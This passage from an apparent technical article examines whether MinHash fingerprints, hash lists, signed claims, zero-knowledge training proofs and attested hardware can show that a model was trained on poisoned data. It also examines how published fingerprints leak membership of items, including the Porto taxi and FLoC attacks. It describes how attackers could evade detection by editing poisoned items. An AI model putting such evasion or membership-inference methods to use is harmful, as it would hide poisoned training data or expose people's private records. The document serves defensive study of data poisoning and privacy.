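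After an unexplained digest mismatch, a user should reject the copy or compare it with a hash list. The fingerprint can still help with sorting and searching datasets, but the user should rely on the cryptographic hashes to decide whether to trust the copy.

A digest of the whole dataset does not help to find reused known-bad data, because changing a single item changes the digest. A list of hashes of the bad items is more robust. An attacker can change every value in the dataset's MinHash fingerprint by adding a few hundred new items, but the old items keep their hashes and still match the list. To avoid a match, the attacker would have to edit every old item, though a trivial edit to each would be enough. Finding the edited copies would again require document signatures or perceptual hashes.

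## What a published fingerprint proves to a third party

Trail of Bits wants AIBOM tools to use Datasig's fingerprints to find out whether a model was trained on poisoned data. If researchers discover that a dataset in circulation is poisoned, a company that uses a model can compare the fingerprint in the model's AIBOM with the poisoned dataset's fingerprint.

If the developer trained on that dataset or a slightly edited copy, almost all the values will match. If the poisoned data made up only a small part of a larger corpus, the comparison will often show nothing. In both cases, the company has to trust that the fingerprint describes the data the model learned from.

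### Ten thousand poisoned items in a corpus of 10 million

Suppose a training corpus of 10 million items contains all 10,000 items of a poisoned set. The Jaccard similarity is 0.1%, the same as in the earlier example of 1,000 bad items in a million, so about two times in three the 400-value fingerprints will have no matches, just like those of two datasets with nothing in common.

The Jaccard similarity J of two sets can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one. For a 95% chance of at least one match among 400 MinHash values, J has to be at least 0.75%. To reach that similarity with a corpus of 10 million items, a poisoned set would need about 75,000 items, even if the corpus contained all of them.

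A match is strong evidence of a shared item, because two different items practically never have the same 64-bit value. But the shared item may be harmless, since a poisoned dataset often consists mostly of clean data. The poisoned version of MNIST described earlier has 60,000 original images and 200 synthetic ones. If a developer trained on the original images alone, nearly all the values would match, and a third party could wrongly conclude that the developer had used the poisoned version.

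Investigators can avoid this mistake by fingerprinting only the 200 synthetic images. The clean training set would then produce no matches, and the poisoned one would produce at least one match 74% of the time. But investigators first have to work out which items are poisoned.

### Containment

Containment, the share of one set that is also in another, is a better measure for this purpose. Here the containment of the poisoned set in the corpus is 100%, and adding more clean documents would lower J further but leave containment unchanged.

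The earlier method of converting J into a number of shared items doesn't work here with 400 values. No matches gives an estimate of zero shared items, and one match gives about 25,000, which is two and a half times the size of the poisoned set, so the method can't produce a containment estimate between 0% and 250%.

A longer fingerprint of about 3,000 values, or 24 kilobytes, would give a 95% chance of at least one match. Estimating the number of shared items to within 10% would take about 384,000 values, or 3.1 megabytes, for each dataset. A list of SHA-256 hashes of the 10,000 poisoned items takes up only 320 kilobytes and lets any developer search a corpus for exact matches. Researchers who identify poisoned items should therefore publish a hash list instead of a fingerprint.

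An outsider who can't search the corpus needs the developer to publish a different record. One option is the fixed-threshold sample from the discussion of backdoors, which keeps every hash below a certain value. If the developer publishes the hashes in the lowest 1% of the range, the sample for 10 million items has about 100,000 hashes and takes up 800 kilobytes. About 100 of the 10,000 poisoned items also have hashes in that range, and the outsider can look up each of them. If half are in the sample, containment is about 50%, with a 95% error margin of about 10 percentage points. If the corpus contained just 300 poisoned items, the sample would include at least one of them with 95% probability. But the sample grows with the corpus and would take up 80 megabytes for a billion items.

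The developer could also list each source dataset separately in the AIBOM, with its own fingerprint. If one source was the poisoned set, its fingerprint would match the poisoned set's at every position, however large the combined corpus. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposed AIBOM design, includes a structure for describing a dataset made from several others. This method works only if the developer knows where the data came from, and it would miss poisoned items scattered across a web crawl.

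### A fingerprint describes a dataset, not a model

A developer could fingerprint a clean dataset and train on a different one, or leave the data from a late stage of fine-tuning out of the fingerprint. An honest developer could also publish a misleading fingerprint if an intruder changed the files between fingerprinting and training. The fingerprint would look normal in all these cases.

The easiest way to link a dataset to a model is a signed statement. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that model producers sign claims about their models. One such claim is that the producer made a model by a given process from given inputs, which could include a dataset's digest and fingerprint. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. If a claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting that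 producer. The guide also advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between training and publication.

Dahme proposes signing the output of every stage of data preparation. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the dataset's root hash and stops if it differs from the signed one. The developer can also publish the root in an append-only log, which prevents anyone from replacing it unnoticed after an incident. These measures protect an honest developer from intruders, but outsiders still have to trust the developer, who controls the training program and could disable the check.

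The root hash also allows short proofs about individual items. It comes from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. In a dataset of 10 million items, a developer can prove that one item is present by supplying about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Investigators looking for poison usually want proof that an item is absent, which is harder. The developer would have to sort the items by hash and show the two neighbours that the missing hash would fall between. Someone would also have to check that the whole list was sorted.

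*Dataset Identifiers in Machine Learning Model Signature for Lineage Tracing* (Max, 2025) proposes a system that registers each approved dataset and writes its identifier into the model's checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Models derived from the original inherit its identifiers and add their own, which would help to find every model descended from a poisoned dataset. When it saves a checkpoint, the system compares the size of the training data with the registered size and stops if they differ. This check would catch added items, but it could miss flipped labels or items replaced with others of the same size.

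### Proofs of training

Cryptography can, in principle, remove the need to trust the developer's word. The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that the developer can't later claim it refers to different data. A MinHash fingerprint is neither hiding nor binding, because it reveals information about some items and many different datasets share the same fingerprint. A cryptographic hash of the dataset combined with a secret random number can serve as a commitment.

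The developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training for one type of model. The proof shows that the developer knows a dataset matching the commitment and that running the stated training algorithm on it produces the committed model.

Such proofs take a lot of computation because they have to cover every calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it takes many steps, each depending on the last, and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. One pass through the MNIST training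 images in batches of 64 takes 938 steps, so proving it at that speed would take more than nine days.

Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove if it changes only a small number of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, or about five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. The proof also covers which items the program selected for each batch. *ZKPROV* (2025) reports proofs that take about a second and link a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters to its dataset, which is far too fast to include a replay of the training.

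| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to create | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 for the commitment | 30 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training with a privacy guarantee | Logistic regression, 41,000 parameters | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One training step | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
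| Kaizen | One training step | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One fine-tuning step | Language model, added parameters only | 16.8–31.2 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds for the final proof |
| ZKPROV | Link between model and dataset | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 0.8–1.5 seconds | 0.4–1.1 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Model's score on text chosen by an auditor | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

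The last system is fast because it proves nothing about the training data. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The times are sums of separate measurements of the model's components. An auditor could use known poisoned documents as the test text, since unusually good predictions suggest that a text was in the training data. But this is weak evidence, as Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests can't reliably determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

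Even a complete proof of training would not show that the dataset was free of poison, so the auditor also needs a proof about the contents of the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes how ZKAudit provides one. The developer first proves that the committed model came from the committed dataset, and auditors can later request the result of any function of the model and dataset, with a proof that the result is correct. The function could count how many of the 10,000 poisoned items are in the dataset. That would give the exact containment without revealing the rest of the data, making a MinHash fingerprint unnecessary.

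In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that covered every step from data collection to the finished product. One of the gaps they identified was the processing of raw data into a training set. If a developer removes duplicates or filters documents during that step, a proof about the original collection provides little evidence about the data the model was trained on.

### Training on attested hardware

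Special hardware is a faster alternative to proving each calculation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor where even the operating system can't read or alter the running program. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the program by its hash. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current systems extend this protection from the main processor to the graphics processors that do most of the computation in AI training. An outsider checks one report from each.

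Older graphics processors lack this protection, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) calls training a large model entirely on a protected main processor "often impractical". It instead leaves the heavy calculations to an unprotected graphics processor and has the protected main processor recompute a random sample of them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes software that attests individual training steps. The certificate is so large that the program sends it to the verifier instead of storing it.

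An attested program could also compute the dataset's fingerprint, updating the 400 minima as it passes each item to the model. The fingerprint would then describe the data the model received, including any changes made to the files just before training. *PAL\*M* (2026) instead uses an incremental multiset hash in its attestation system. Neither this hash nor a MinHash fingerprint depends on the order of the items, but only the hash counts repeats. It checks for an exact match, so it would reveal a single changed item but couldn't show how similar two datasets are.

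Attestation requires a third party to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer, and the hardware can be attacked. *PAL\*M* cites TEE.fail, an attack that breaks trusted execution environments by intercepting data on its way to and from memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer training on its own hardware would have.

### What outsiders can learn from a published fingerprint

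Anyone who has an item and knows the hash functions can test whether it is in a fingerprinted dataset. Turati and colleagues set out the test. The outsider hashes the item with each function and compares the results with the published minima:

- If any result is lower than the published minimum, the item is not in the dataset. If it were, the minimum would be at least as low.
- If none is lower and at least one is equal, the item is almost certainly in the dataset.
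- If all the results are higher, the test is inconclusive.

In the earlier worked example, dataset A contained items 1 to 6 and had the fingerprint (2, 0, 2, 1). Item 7 has the values 0, 4, 5 and 4. The first value is lower than the fingerprint's first minimum, 2, so item 7 can't be in A. Item 4 has the values 2, 0, 9 and 5, which match the first two minima, so an outsider would conclude that item 4 is in A. Item 6 is also in A, but an outsider can't tell, because its values of 8, 10, 10 and 8 are all above the minima.

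A fingerprint reveals more about a smaller dataset. The table shows the chance that testing a random item gives a definite answer. This chance is nearly the same for items inside and outside the dataset.

| Items in the dataset | 400-value fingerprint | Sample of the lowest 1% of hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 1% |
| 60,000 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.004% | 1% |

A fingerprint reveals little about whether a particular web page is in a large corpus, but it could expose a third of the patients in a medical dataset of 1,000 records. Fingerprinting each source or training stage separately, as advised, increases this risk because those datasets are smaller. The 1% sample measures containment much better, but it also reveals far more about the items in a large corpus.

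Using a cryptographic hash function doesn't prevent the test, because the outsider guesses an item and hashes it rather than reversing the hash. Guessing a long, unpublished document is infeasible unless the outsider already has a copy. Short records are easier to guess, and Turati and colleagues point out that if there are few enough possible values, an attacker can hash them all in advance.

### Attacks on systems that used hashes for privacy

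Turati and colleagues tried the test on MinHash Hierarchy, a system for studying traffic without tracking individuals. Each roadside checkpoint stores a MinHash signature of the vehicles that have passed it. The original dataset was not public, so they used 30,000 taxi journeys in Porto and treated each as a different vehicle. They divided the area into 7,744 checkpoints and used 200 hash functions.

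For each vehicle, they ruled out every checkpoint whose signature showed that the vehicle had not passed. This left an average of about 805 possible checkpoints, or 10% of the map, while the real journeys passed about 26. Some journeys were much easier to find, and in one case the test left only two possible routes. Signatures from quiet areas revealed the most because few vehicles passed each checkpoint there, just as fingerprints of small datasets reveal more than those of large ones.

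They also attacked FLoC, a targeted advertising system that Google proposed and later abandoned. FLoC grouped people by hashing their browsing histories with SimHash instead of MinHash. Using film-viewing histories in place of browsing data, they reconstructed at least 10% of the history in about 28% of cases.

The designers of MinHash Hierarchy had claimed that it was differentially private. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what an algorithm publishes. Adding or removing that person may change the probability of any given output only by a fixed factor, written e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. Formally, for any output O and any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, an algorithm M must satisfy:

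P[M(D₁) = O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) = O]

Turati and colleagues disproved the claim with a counterexample. Suppose the hash functions are fixed and one item supplies a minimum. The algorithm outputs that minimum with probability 1 if the item is in the dataset and probability 0 if it is removed. No value of ε satisfies the inequality, because any factor multiplied by zero is zero.

Liang, Choi and colleagues also prove that MinHash with public hash functions is not differentially private. They show that a weaker guarantee, distributional differential privacy, holds without added noise if the dataset has enough min-entropy, meaning that an observer's best guess at the whole dataset is sufficiently unlikely to be right. That assumption might be reasonable for a company's private messages, but it is harder to justify for a corpus built from public web crawls with a published filter, because an outsider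 could reconstruct most of it.

### Secret keys prevent outside comparisons

If the hash functions are secret, the test for individual items no longer works, and Liang, Choi and colleagues prove that comparison results are differentially private without added noise. But then outsiders can't compute a comparable fingerprint of the poisoned dataset.

This conflict is hard to avoid because the same test can detect poisoned documents and violate people's privacy. An investigator can hash 10,000 poisoned documents to check whether they are in a corpus, and an attacker can do the same with 10,000 medical records.

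As a compromise, a trusted organisation could hold the key and run the comparisons, with the limits on repeated queries discussed in the previous section. Alternatively, the two parties could compare their data directly, using an efficient protocol from Liang, Choi and colleagues that adds random noise to the number of matches. The noise matters little when two datasets share half their items and about a third of the 400 values match. But in the example of 10,000 poisoned items in 10 million, the expected number of matches is only 0.4, so even a little noise would hide it.

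Adding noise to the published fingerprint itself would give two copies of the same dataset different fingerprints, so a single mismatch would no longer prove a change. Turati and colleagues also warn that existing private versions of MinHash protect one signature at a time, and nobody has shown that the protection holds when an attacker combines many of them. A developer who publishes a fingerprint for every source and every release would give an attacker many signatures to combine.

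### Integrity fields in AIBOM standards

The main formats for bills of materials have fields for exact hashes of datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists SPDX, an ISO/IEC standard, and CycloneDX, an Ecma standard, among the three dominant formats for ordinary software. According to *TAIBOM*, a developer can describe a dataset in SPDX as a file or package with checksums, and in CycloneDX as a data component with hashes. *TAIBOM* criticises both formats for not recording how a dataset was used, such as for training or testing. Its design adds signed records that link each dataset's hash to a training configuration and the resulting model.

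None of these descriptions includes a field for similarity fingerprints. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) proposes a "family fingerprint", but this records which models a model descends from. The paper finds no clear counterpart for it in SPDX 3.0 or CycloneDX 1.6. A developer could use CycloneDX's external references to link to a MinHash fingerprint, but other people's tools would not be able to interpret it.

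Government guidance also favours exact hashes. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from all seven G7 countries jointly published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The ten elements for datasets include a "dataset hash", defined as a cryptographic value, such as a hash of the dataset file. Others cover the dataset's origin and statistical properties, such as the mean and variance, but none is a similarity fingerprint. The guidance is voluntary, although the group notes that laws in some countries may already require certain elements. Additional elements are allowed, so a developer could include a fingerprint.

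The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group lists both a hash and the algorithm that produced it for models, but only the hash for datasets. Omitting the algorithm is a minor problem for an exact hash, since there are only a few common algorithms to try, but it would be a serious one for a MinHash fingerprint, which can't be compared without the specific hash functions used to make it.

In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers software in general. The new elements include a hash value and hash algorithm for each component, according to the Australian partner, ASD's ACSC (2026). *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) similarly recommends cryptographic links to datasets, so that a developer can document the data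 without publishing it.

C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of photos, videos and other media, provides a precedent for accepting approximate matches. Balan and colleagues explain that it links a file to its record with a cryptographic hash but also allows "soft bindings", such as content fingerprints and invisible watermarks, which can still identify a picture after someone resizes or converts it. These bindings apply to individual media files rather than whole datasets.

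To make comparison possible, a similar field for datasets would need to include the 400 values, the hash functions and their keys, how the program serialised each item, and whether it included the labels. Converting similarity into containment also requires the number of distinct items. The entry should also name the training stage in which the developer used the dataset and include an exact digest.
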